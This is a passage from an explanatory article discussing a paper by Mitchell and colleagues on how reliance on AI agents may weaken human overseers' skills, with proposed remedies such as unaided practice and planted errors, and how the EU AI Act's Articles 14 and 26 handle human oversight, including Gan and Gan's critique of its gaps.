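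Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the person has to follow and authorise as they happen. They also consider the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that using an explanation takes attention and judgement, which they expect heavy use of agents to weaken. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows how large the effect is.

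The paper's suggested remedies include having overseers regularly do the work without AI, rotating them between tasks, and planting known errors in an agent's output. An overseer who misses the planted errors could take a break or get more training. Organisations could also check whether people are spending less time on each review while their approval rate stays the same. As the paper acknowledges, such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and employers could misuse the data.

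### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or disregard the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

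These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems.

According to Gan and Gan, the AI Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they could still cope if an automated check became unavailable. The American rules for nuclear reactor operators, by contrast, require both regular practice and regular tests. Under the AI Act, a company could put an experienced reviewer in charge of an AI system that takes over all the reviewer's routine work, without requiring the reviewer to do any set amount of unaided practice.
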